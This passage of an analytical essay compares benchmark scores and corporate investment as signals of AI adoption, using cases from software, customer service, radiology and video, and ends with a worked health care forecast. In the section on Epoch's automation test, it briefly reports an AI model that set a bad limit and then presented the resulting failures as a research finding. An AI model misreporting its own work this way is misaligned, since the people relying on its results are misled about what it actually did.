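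Those two capability values are recent readings. On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first at 169. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, gives about 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, and notes that its margin of error overlaps with GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

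Epoch's scores also change after publication. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* earlier gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Fable 5.1 164, two or three points below their October values. A gap of two or three points between models therefore means little. Lee also reports that GPT-6 Astra led overall but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering, a difference that a single overall score doesn't show.

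### Where scores fail as forecasts of use

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, but work that passes an automatic check may still be unusable. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, asked the maintainers of several software projects to review code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half.

SWE-bench Verified also draws its problems from public code, so a model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly for this reason. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 95.5% on the benchmark (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). On private code that companies had licensed for testing, the later Fable 5.1 completed 38.8% of attempts, according to Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026). Harder problems probably explain some of that difference, and the private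 test has only ten tasks, but the gap is large enough to make the public score a risky basis for forecasts. Faulty tests are also common. Of eight benchmarks that Epoch reviewed in October 2026, it verified one, graded three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

Even an accurate score doesn't show how much time and money the model took to get it. Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. However, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and more than four minutes to begin its answer. An insurer can't leave a caller waiting for four minutes, so its call centre would use a smaller, faster model instead of the one with the record score.

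Reliability matters more to a firm than average performance, because customers will complain if the same request gets a correct refund one day and a refusal the next. In τ-bench, a 2024 test, AI agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The best model at the time completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but it succeeded on all eight tries for fewer than a quarter of them.

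Benchmarks count a model's wrong answers but don't measure how much money those answers can cost a firm. In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misdescribed the refund rules. The sum was small, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told people. Benchmarks also don't measure the work of changing procedures, training staff and connecting old records, which often determines whether a firm uses a system at all.

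### Tests closer to paid work

Since 2025 several groups have built tests around work that somebody would pay for.

| Test | What counts as success | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts rate the AI's work as good as a professional's, or better | 48% (September 2025) | 83% (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | A reasonable client would accept the finished project | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
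| Epoch's own work tasks | The work meets the standard for an Epoch employee | None; leaders met 65% of the criteria (October 2026) | None (November 2026) |

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared AI and human results without knowing which were which. The model gets a clear request and all the files it needs. Much of an ordinary job is finding out what the client wants and where the files are, so GDPval probably overstates how well AI would do these jobs.

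Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is a harder benchmark, based on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

Scores on the index, previously near zero, rose in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, compared with 4.2% for the previous leader. Hinchcliffe gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, takes the gain as proof that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. He also notes that Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. The two tests of professional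 work therefore rank these Anthropic models differently.

Some of the rise to 15.8% came from better test conditions. The first models had a budget of $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150, better software for operating a computer, and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. If Fable 5 had spent its whole budget every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950 (150 / 0.158), more than the $633 that clients paid professionals on average. Actual spending was lower because most projects finished under the limit. At a success rate of 41.3%, the maximum cost per accepted project would be about $360. The client would also have to inspect every project to find the good ones.

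That inspection is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models. The judge ranked the models correctly but greatly overrated the new ones, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% where human judges gave 6.3%. Forecasters should be wary of any test of professional work in which one AI grades another.

The projects exclude work that involves dealing directly with customers, so the index doesn't apply to call centres. A high score also doesn't mean that clients will stop hiring freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours.

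*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six AI models on Epoch's own work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with no human help and about as much background as a new employee would get. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average. They may have met the easier criteria, so this score does not mean that they are 65% of the way to automating the work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

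Hong ran the newer models in November, and none met the employee standard, including the two top-ranked models on the ECI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Epoch is one small research organisation with demanding editors, and a firm that wants routine reports might accept work that Epoch would send back.

Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 can usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this task in its daily work. This is the most direct link between a test result and adoption in any of these projects, although the same people ran the test and adopted the AI. Removing tasks that AI can do also keeps the average score down, so a flat average over several years could conceal steady automation.

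In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) object to tests that try to represent the whole economy. They expect AI revenue to come mainly from a few valuable fields, and their test covers subjects such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% when it was released. In a later article, Kan and colleagues observe that many tasks aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. If they are right, their test may be a good guide to AI companies' sales but a poor one to diffusion, because it deliberately leaves out insurance, property and government.

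### METR's trial of experienced developers

Critics of benchmarks still quote a study that METR published in July 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

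The trial is still good evidence that people misjudge their own productivity, but it is outdated as a measure of AI because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thought that both results understated the benefit, because some developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR concluded that the design no longer worked and began changing it.

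These refusals are closer to an investment signal than to a test score, since a developer who turns down paid work rather than give up a tool is forgoing money because they value the tool.

### Rules for comparing the two signals

The comparison covers four kinds of work: writing software, customer service, radiology and video production. These rules apply to all of them.

- **Benchmark signal:** the first public test or demonstration in which AI did one of the job's main tasks about as well as an ordinary professional, or completed at least half of a realistic set of tasks.
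- **Investment signal:** the first reported move by a user or exposed firm that involved at least $10 million and that the firm linked to AI. Builders' spending and plans for distant years do not count.
- **Adoption:** the first survey in which at least half of the people in the field used AI for that work.
- **Window:** five years from the signal. If adoption has not reached half by then, the signal was a false alarm.

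| Work | Benchmark or demonstration | First costly move | Measured adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | February 2022 (AlphaCode) | January 2024 (Accenture) | 44% in May 2023, 62% in May 2024 |
| Customer service | October 2024 (τ-bench) | February 2024 (Klarna) | No clear figure for staff; AI resolved about 30% of cases in 2025 |
| Radiology | November 2017 (CheXNet) | None found | 30% in the US in 2020, 48% in Europe in 2024 |
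| Video production | 15 February 2024 (Sora) | 22 February 2024 (Tyler Perry) | No representative figure |

### Writing software: investment came late

In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed at about the level of the median competitor in online programming contests. Contest puzzles are only loosely related to a developer's daily work, so a stricter test would date this milestone later. Adoption figures come from annual surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If adoption grew steadily between surveys, more than half of respondents were using AI tools by about September 2023, 19 months after AlphaCode.

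Four months later, in January 2024, Microsoft announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would give 50,000 developers GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. At the list price of $19 a month per developer, that would cost $11.4 million a year. The purchase barely meets the $10 million rule, and Accenture could easily cancel the subscriptions.

The investment signal was late because developers didn't need their employers to invest. They could subscribe to Copilot for $10 a month from June 2022 and use ChatGPT for free from that November. When individuals can adopt a technology this cheaply, large purchases will tend to confirm adoption that has already happened.

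### Customer service and Klarna's reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced on 27 February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, or two-thirds of the total. According to Klarna, the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and would add $40 million to that year's profit. The telecoms company BT had said nine months earlier that AI might replace about 10,000 of its jobs, including some in customer service, but that was a plan for the end of the decade.

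No benchmark had given a signal by then. τ-bench appeared in June 2024, and the leading model completed fewer than half of the benchmark's tasks on average. In October, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed more than half on average, with 69% of the retail tasks and 46% of the airline tasks. Sierra, which created the test, sells AI agents for customer service, so in this case a commercial market existed before the benchmark.

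Whether the technical signal came before or after Klarna's announcement depends on what counts as a demonstration. In April 2023 Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond published *Generative AI at Work*, a study of about 5,000 support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14%. The study doesn't meet the rule for a demonstration because people were still doing the job. Counting it would put the technical signal ten months before the announcement instead of eight months after.

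In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting human agents again. Klarna added agents for customers who wanted to speak to a person, while AI continued to do more of the work. Six months after many headlines had treated the hiring as a retreat from AI, Klarna said its assistant did the work of 853 agents, 22% more than at the start, and had saved $60 million.

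These are Klarna's own figures, and it was trying to attract investors for much of this time. They still show why a hiring announcement is a poor measure of whether AI has failed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a fuller reversal in August 2025, when it cancelled 45 job cuts it had linked to an AI voice system. Call volumes had been rising, and the bank admitted it still needed the staff.

### Radiology: high scores and record hiring

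In November 2017, a Stanford system called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than the average of four radiologists. A year earlier, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

Hospitals did not follow his advice. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed over 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, and its radiology department used more than 250 AI models. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer consultant radiologists than it needed.

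CheXNet was a fair test of one task, but it was a mistake to treat that task as a radiologist's whole job. Dhanoa and colleagues timed radiologists in Vancouver for a 2013 paper and found that they spent 36% of their working time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the time needed to read each image, it would free 18% of a radiologist's time, and a 22% increase in total workload would use that up (1 / 0.82 = 1.22). The test also overstated how well such systems would work elsewhere. Zech and colleagues found in 2018 that similar software did worse on X-rays from other hospitals in three of five comparisons.

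Hospitals also kept buying scanners. In 2021 the British government set aside £2.3 billion for diagnostic services, including at least 100 new centres for scans and other tests. Forecasters can infer little about AI from this spending, because AI reads the images that scanners produce, and cheaper reading could even increase the demand for scans. Training places are the better signal, because a hospital that starts training a radiologist expects to need one in five years or more. Starting would be reckless if it expected software to take over.

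The benchmark was a false alarm about AI replacing radiologists, and the investment signal was correct. The benchmark is a better forecast of AI use. In a 2024 survey, 48% of European radiologists used AI, up from 20% in 2018, though only 572 responded and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. Adoption could well pass half before November 2027, ten years after CheXNet. The benchmark would then count as a false alarm over five years and a hit over ten. Companies that kept building parking garages were also right over five years, but it is too early to tell whether they will be right in the long run.

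Investment looks like a worse leading indicator if companies that build AI are counted. In 2015, two years before CheXNet, IBM paid $1 billion for Merge Healthcare, a medical-imaging company, so that its Watson system could learn to read scans. In January 2022, it agreed to sell most of its Watson health business. The purchase was a false positive, even though IBM had a great deal of money at stake.

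### Video production: did investment just copy the demonstration?

Sora barely meets the rule for a benchmark signal because OpenAI chose which clips to publish. Tyler Perry based his decision to halt his studio expansion on the same clips, so an analyst who counted Sora and Perry's decision as separate signals would be counting part of the evidence twice.

A reaction can still add information, because Perry knew what a soundstage costs and which scenes he could do without. How much it adds depends on how much more often firms react to technologies that later spread than to those that don't. Suppose an impressive demonstration leads an exposed firm to stop a project in 60% of cases where the technology goes on to spread and in 40% of cases where it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the odds that the technology will spread are 1 to 3 after the demonstration, the firm's reaction raises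 the chance from 25% to 33%. Treating the reaction as an independent signal with a ratio of 3.5 would raise it to 54%.

The other cases involve less copying. Klarna had a month of results from its own customers when it made its announcement, although ChatGPT's release had presumably prompted it to try. Accenture had tested Copilot with its own developers. Radiology offers the strongest evidence that investment can be independent, because hospitals saw the same headlines as everyone else and kept training radiologists.

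A practical way to test an investment signal is to ask what the firm knew that the public did not. If the firm invested within days of a demonstration, without a trial, its decision mostly reflects what the demonstration already showed. A decision made after months of using AI in the firm's own work provides new information, even if a benchmark first gave the firm the idea.

### The score

| Work | Benchmark signal | Investment signal |
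|---|---|---|
| Writing software | Hit, 15 to 27 months ahead | Between 4 months ahead and 8 months late |
| Customer service | Undecided until October 2029 | Undecided until February 2029 |
| Radiology | False alarm | No signal, correctly |
| Video production | Undecided until February 2029 | Undecided until February 2029 |

Benchmarks signaled adoption earlier than investment did in software, by almost two years, and in video, by seven days. Investment was the earlier signal in customer service, by eight months, under a rule that excludes the study of support agents. Radiology is the only case in which a five-year window has closed without wide adoption, which the benchmark had wrongly signaled and investment had not.

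Two settled cases are too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. The benchmark has a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its ratio is 1 and it appears useless. Investment has a false-alarm rate of zero, so its ratio is infinite if Accenture's purchase counts as early and undefined if it counts as late. But that zero comes from a single case, so the 95% confidence interval for the true false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 97.5%.

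### The case for relying on benchmarks

In these four cases, investment signals added little to what tests showed. They came later than the tests in software, derived from them in video and were absent in radiology. Only Klarna provided information that no published test did.

Older benchmarks failed partly because they tested the wrong things, which their designers can correct. The Remote Labor Index tests whole projects, so its steep rise in about a year is much harder to dismiss than a high score on a quiz. Hong and colleagues give a reason to expect a sudden effect. When AI output meets 65% of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix the faults, so it saves little work. Once AI meets the whole standard, people hand over the task, as Epoch did with its charts. If many tasks are close to that threshold, adoption could jump while firms' past spending still looks ordinary, and an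 analyst waiting for cancelled buildings would notice the change too late.

### The case for relying on investment

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that organisational change will determine how fast AI spreads. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, benchmarks will increasingly measure the part of the job that was never holding back adoption.

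Radiology is their best example. AI could read some images well by 2017, but hospitals still had to settle who was liable for a missed tumour, how to get paid for using the software and how to fit it into a working day. Tests of the AI could not have measured those obstacles, but a hospital had to consider them when deciding how many radiologists to train. Across US businesses, AI use has also grown more slowly than benchmark scores. While the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, the share of businesses using AI in the Census Bureau's survey rose from 17.3% to 24.6%.

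This argument supports investment signals like Klarna's figures and the hospitals' training places, which came from organisations that had tried AI or knew the work from the inside. Perry's halt and Accenture's seats show that a large sum of money is not enough to make a good signal. Outsiders will rarely find figures as good as Klarna's, because few firms publish what share of their work AI does.

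Benchmarks seem more useful for identifying which tasks to watch, and investment for judging whether organisations are ready to change how they do those tasks. I base this at least as much on the mechanisms linking each signal to diffusion as on the timing of the signals.

### What four cases cannot settle

All four cases are famous, so anyone who writes rules for them already knows roughly how they turned out. A blind test would give the rules to someone who had never heard of Klarna or CheXNet and ask them to date the signals in randomly chosen fields, such as pharmacy, surveying or payroll.

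The finding that investment gave no false alarm in radiology also depends on not having found a hospital that acted because of AI. A clinic that dropped two training posts in 2018 for that reason would not have made the news, and counting such clinics might reveal another false alarm.

More cases would help, but the number needed depends on how much the signals' false-alarm rates differ. If benchmarks gave false alarms for 80% of technologies that fail to spread and investment did for 20%, about ten failed technologies for each signal would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the true rates were 50% and 40%, an analyst would need nearly 400 for each, which is probably more than anyone could document.

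## Turning the signals into a forecast

With so few settled cases, a forecaster has to choose likelihood ratios by judgment, write them down and check later whether they improved the forecast. The steps below do this for US health care. The survey figures are real, but the probabilities and likelihood ratios are illustrative.

### Write a question that a published number can settle

"Will AI spread in health care?" has no clear answer, because the available measures differ so much. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations regularly used AI, far above the Census Bureau's 24.6% of businesses. The question therefore has to name its data series as well as its date:

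"Will at least 40% of US health care and social assistance businesses report using AI in any business function, on average over the last six Census Bureau surveys of 2027, as published by 31 January 2028?"

The average matters because single surveys fluctuate. Kent Applied's results table shows the health care figure falling from 21.6% to 18.6% in two weeks early in 2026, then returning to 21.8% two weeks later. Six surveys together also cover the Bureau's whole sample once.

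The choice of series also determines which investments are relevant. A two-doctor practice counts as much as a hospital in this survey, so a big hospital's AI contract barely affects the result. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the industry figures also leave out businesses that operate in more than one sector, such as a hospital group that also sells insurance.

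A good question also includes rules for handling changes in the data. The Bureau missed three surveys because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and never made them up. According to Willison, the survey also switched to the name "Super Intelligence" on 19 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9% of businesses now don't know whether they use AI, compared with 10% to 11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name is the reason.

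In health care, the share fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first survey with the new name. The fall may be chance, since an equally large drop early in the year came without any change in wording. A reasonable rule would be to ignore the new name, cancel the forecast question if the Bureau stops asking about "any business function", and accept an average of four or five surveys if some are missing.

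### Start from the trend

Before looking at any signal, the forecaster should work out what would happen if the trend continued. Kent Applied's figures for AI use in health care, averaged over sets of six surveys, were 20.7%, 20.9%, 22.8% and 25.0% between November 2025 and early October 2026. Use hardly grew at first, then grew faster.

The last six surveys of 2027 fall about 64 weeks after the most recent of these averages. If use keeps growing at its rate over the whole period covered by the averages, it will reach about 33% by then. If it grows at the faster rate seen since the second average, it will reach about 36%. To reach 40%, it would have to grow over a third faster than it has recently. That is possible but unlikely, so the example starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25 (0.2 / 0.8).

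For a question less than six months ahead, firms' expectations are probably a better starting point. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that businesses' answers to the Census Bureau's AI supplement, run from November 2025 to February 2026, implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. Actual use averaged 21.1% over the six surveys from mid-May to late July. The Census Bureau reported that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in May 2026 and roughly 39% expected to within six months, so a forecast for that industry in November could have started near 39%.

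Extrapolating one year of data in a straight line is nearly useless for forecasting ten years ahead. The record of similar technologies is a better guide, but the cases in which investment came before wide use are mostly famous successes, so a starting probability based on them would be too high.

### Grade each signal

Suppose that in early 2027, doctors in a blind test rate an AI system's notes on patient visits as highly as notes by other doctors. Suppose also that several regional groups of doctors' offices then sign three-year contracts for AI that writes such notes, with exit fees of half the remaining price.

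The test result gets a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It removes one doubt about the technology, but good test results are also common in fields where use then grows slowly, such as radiology. The contracts get a ratio of 3 because they would be expensive to leave and concern the kind of business the survey mostly counts. A ratio of 3 might mean the forecaster expects to see such contracts in 60% of cases where use reaches 40%, and in 20% of cases where it does not.

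The grade has to account for why the groups probably signed the contracts. They may have had to replace their old record-keeping software anyway, and the new supplier may have included the AI at no extra cost. The contracts would then be expensive to leave for reasons unrelated to AI, and the doctors might never switch the AI on. Evidence that the groups had tested the AI for six months and paid separately for it would make this explanation much less likely.

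### Update the odds

Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 3 = 1.125. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability here is 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

But the doctors' groups may have signed partly because they read about the test. Publicity would then produce more contracts even in cases where use never reaches 40%. If such contracts appear in 30% of those cases instead of 20%, the ratio falls to 2 (60 / 30) and the forecast to 43%.

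A press statement would change the forecast much less. Suppose the groups had only announced that AI would be "at the heart of patient care". If the forecaster expects such statements in 88% of cases where use reaches 40% and in 80% of cases where it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.1.

| Evidence | Odds | Chance of reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Trend only | 0.25 | 20% |
| Test result | 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 | 27% |
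| Test result and independent contracts | 0.375 × 3 = 1.125 | 53% |
| Test result and contracts partly caused by it | 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 | 43% |
| Test result and a press statement | 0.375 × 1.1 = 0.41 | 29% |

Doubt about whether the contracts were related to AI lowers the forecast further. If there is an even chance that they were unrelated, the forecast is halfway between 43% and 27%, or 35%.

The starting probability matters even more. With the same test result and a ratio of 2 for the contracts, a forecaster who began at 10% would end at 25%, and one who began at 30% would end at 56%. Spending an hour on the trend may therefore improve the forecast more than refining the ratio for one contract for the same amount of time.

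### Record the forecast and score it

The forecaster should record the question, the date, the starting probability, and each ratio with the reason for it. They should also record what the forecast would have been without the investment signal, so that they can judge whether the signal was worth collecting.

The Brier score is a simple way to compare the versions. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

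| Forecast | Score if use reaches 40% | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Trend only, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Trend and test result, 27% | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Trend, test result and contracts, 43% | 0.32 | 0.18 |

One question can't show which version is best, because the ranking depends entirely on how that question turns out. If the third version has a lower average score over several dozen questions in different industries, that would be good evidence that investment signals add something to benchmarks. The questions should not all depend on the same event. If a single new AI model raises use in 30 industries at once, the 30 results are closer to one observation than to 30.

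### Match the signal to the question

The contracts warranted the largest ratio because the question was about use by doctors' offices. A new data centre in Ohio would have warranted a ratio close to 1, however expensive it was.

| Question | Most useful signal | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI be able to do? | Benchmarks | The test may leave out much of the job |
| How much computing will there be? | Builders' spending | Late power connections and changes in accounting |
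| How widely do firms use AI now? | Users' spending | Subscriptions that nobody uses |
| What work do firms expect AI to take over? | Exposed firms' cancellations | Weak demand, interest rates and other causes |

Cancellations are evidence of expected displacement, which has so far been much greater than the displacement firms report. Tabarrok describes two rounds of a Census Bureau survey in which businesses reported how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the round that began in late 2023, 2.6% said AI had reduced their employment and 2.8% said it had increased it. Two years later, when far more businesses were using AI, 2.0% reported a reduction and 2.3% an increase.

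*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, but the average prediction across all the executives was that it would cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. A forecaster asked whether AI will cut jobs in an industry by 10% within three years should therefore start from a low probability, and should not raise it much because a company cancels an office building.

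### A quarterly checklist

For a forecasting question that runs for a year or more, checking the sources once a quarter is enough. Most of the useful ones change slowly, and checking every day makes it easy to overreact to headlines.

| What to check | What to look for | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Tests that resemble the work in the question | Days after a model's release |
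| Planning records | New, changed or withdrawn applications by exposed firms | Days to weeks |
| Census Bureau survey | AI use, six-month expectations and any change in wording | About 18 days after the two weeks it covers |
| Payment data | Share of firms paying for AI | About a month |
| Earnings calls and quarterly accounts | Contracts signed, renewed or dropped | Three to six weeks after the quarter |
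| Surveys of workers | Share of working hours in which people use AI | New results once a quarter |
| Annual reports | Purchase commitments | Up to about three months after the year ends |
| Annual official statistics | Whether earlier forecasts were right | Almost two years |

The last delay comes from the Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey. Newsroom America lists the survey's second release, which covers 2024, for 24 November 2026.

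Because the sources are published with different delays, a forecast made in early January 2027 would combine benchmark results from December, Census figures up to mid-December, company accounts up to September and official annual statistics for 2024. If the accounts look weaker than the Census figures, this may be because they cover an earlier period.

After going through the list, the forecaster should update only for events that are new since the last quarter. The forecast already accounts for older contracts, even if a new article mentions them.

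### What expert panels have predicted

A forecaster could start from other people's predictions instead of a trend. The most systematic source of these is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, surveys every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, whose median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030.

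The panel's question about the share of US work hours assisted by AI follows most of the rules above. It specifies a year and will be resolved using a later edition of a St. Louis Fed study or, if there isn't one, a similar study chosen by an expert panel. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows a quarterly series for these hours, based on a survey of workers. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a small prediction market on the same question, lists the experts' earlier medians as 4% for 2025 and 8% for 2027. Traders there put a 52% chance on a 2027 figure below 10%, which roughly agrees with the experts.

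Nobody can score the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 yet, but the panel's forecasts of AI capability are easier to check, and they were too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out below the article that this meant five correct answers out of 15, two more than earlier models had solved between them. That makes the jump less impressive, but it still came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

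Something similar happened in spring 2026, when the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Task length is the time a human expert needs. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

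I would use the panel's forecasts of AI use, including the figure of 18% of working hours, without adjusting them upwards. The experts have underestimated what AI can do, but their forecast of hours depends largely on how fast organisations change. Businesses' own forecasts of their AI use have been close, and in the latest check slightly too high.

The panel's median forecast was that the world's largest data centres would have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, compared with an estimated 36 in 2024. This falls within the International Energy Agency's range of 62 to 108, but the experts may well have consulted that range, so the agreement adds little support for their forecast.

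Forecasts about AI use by firms are otherwise scarce. Metaculus' *What percentage of businesses are using AI* estimates that 63.5% of businesses will use AI in five or more functions in 2029, based on predictions from ten people. An estimate like that is better than no starting point, but a forecaster should be ready to abandon it when real data arrive.

The forecast used as the starting point should replace the trend rather than count as another signal. The panellists have already seen the same benchmarks and announcements as everyone else, so multiplying their forecast by a ratio for last year's test results would count those results twice.

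### What bond yields imply

Bond investors have far more money at stake than a forecasting panel does. In theory, long-term interest rates should reveal whether they expect AI to transform the economy. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they fear that AI will kill everyone. In either case, interest rates rise to attract savers. Greater uncertainty about the future lowers rates, because people save more as a precaution.

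*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tested this on US government bonds. Its latest version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

They then split the releases by whether Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer or further away. Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases that brought the date closer. Across all 30 releases, a fall this large in the 15 trading days either side of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time by one test and 8% by another, after adjusting for the number of bonds examined. With 30 days either side, the figures were 13% and 15%, so the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

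The fall in yields is surprising, since good news about AI should have raised them if investors expected faster growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or an end to scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points.

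Yields could also fall for reasons compatible with optimism about AI. The gains might go mostly to wealthy people, who save much of their income and buy bonds. Or AI might increase tax revenue and make government debt safer, an explanation that Andrews and Farboodi attribute to Howard Kung and his colleagues. Kung worked on *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which questions whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. In a follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download.

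Wachter and Wachter, cited by Andrews and Farboodi, used a model of the economy to infer expectations from big technology companies' capital spending and industry forecasts. They found that spending on this scale implies high expected GDP growth, with large uncertainty.

The bond study is reasonable evidence that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. It does not help much with the health care question, because the fall in yields fits both higher and lower expected growth, and neither would show how many doctors' offices will use AI by 2027. A likelihood ratio of 1 is therefore appropriate for that question.

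### Common mistakes

Forecasters can easily count the same contract three times. The doctors' group announces it, the software company includes it in its quarterly orders, and a newspaper cites both in an article about AI in medicine. Treating these as three separate signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the health care forecast from 27% to 75%, while counting the contract once would raise it only to 43%. Forecasters can avoid this error by recording each investment decision once, however many articles or filings mention it.

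A lack of news misleads in a different way. Suppose the forecaster hears of no contracts after the test result. If every such contract became public, the ratio for hearing of none would be 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57, and the forecast should fall from 27% to 18%. But doctors' groups rarely publish their contracts. If only one in ten became public, the ratio would be 0.94 / 0.97, and the forecast should stay at about 27%. A forecaster should estimate how likely the news was to come out before treating its absence as evidence.

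Measures can also stop working once firms know that people use them. If investors reward AI spending, a company can call an ordinary software upgrade an AI investment, and its executives can learn which phrases raise an automated score of their earnings calls. AI developers can likewise tune their models to a well-known benchmark. A forecaster can check each year whether higher earnings-call scores are still followed by higher spending a year later, and should lower the ratio for those scores if they are not.

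This is one reason to settle the health care question with the Census Bureau's survey instead of a count of companies that mention AI in their annual reports. The survey has its own errors, but the Bureau does not publish individual answers, so a doctors' office has nothing to gain by exaggerating.
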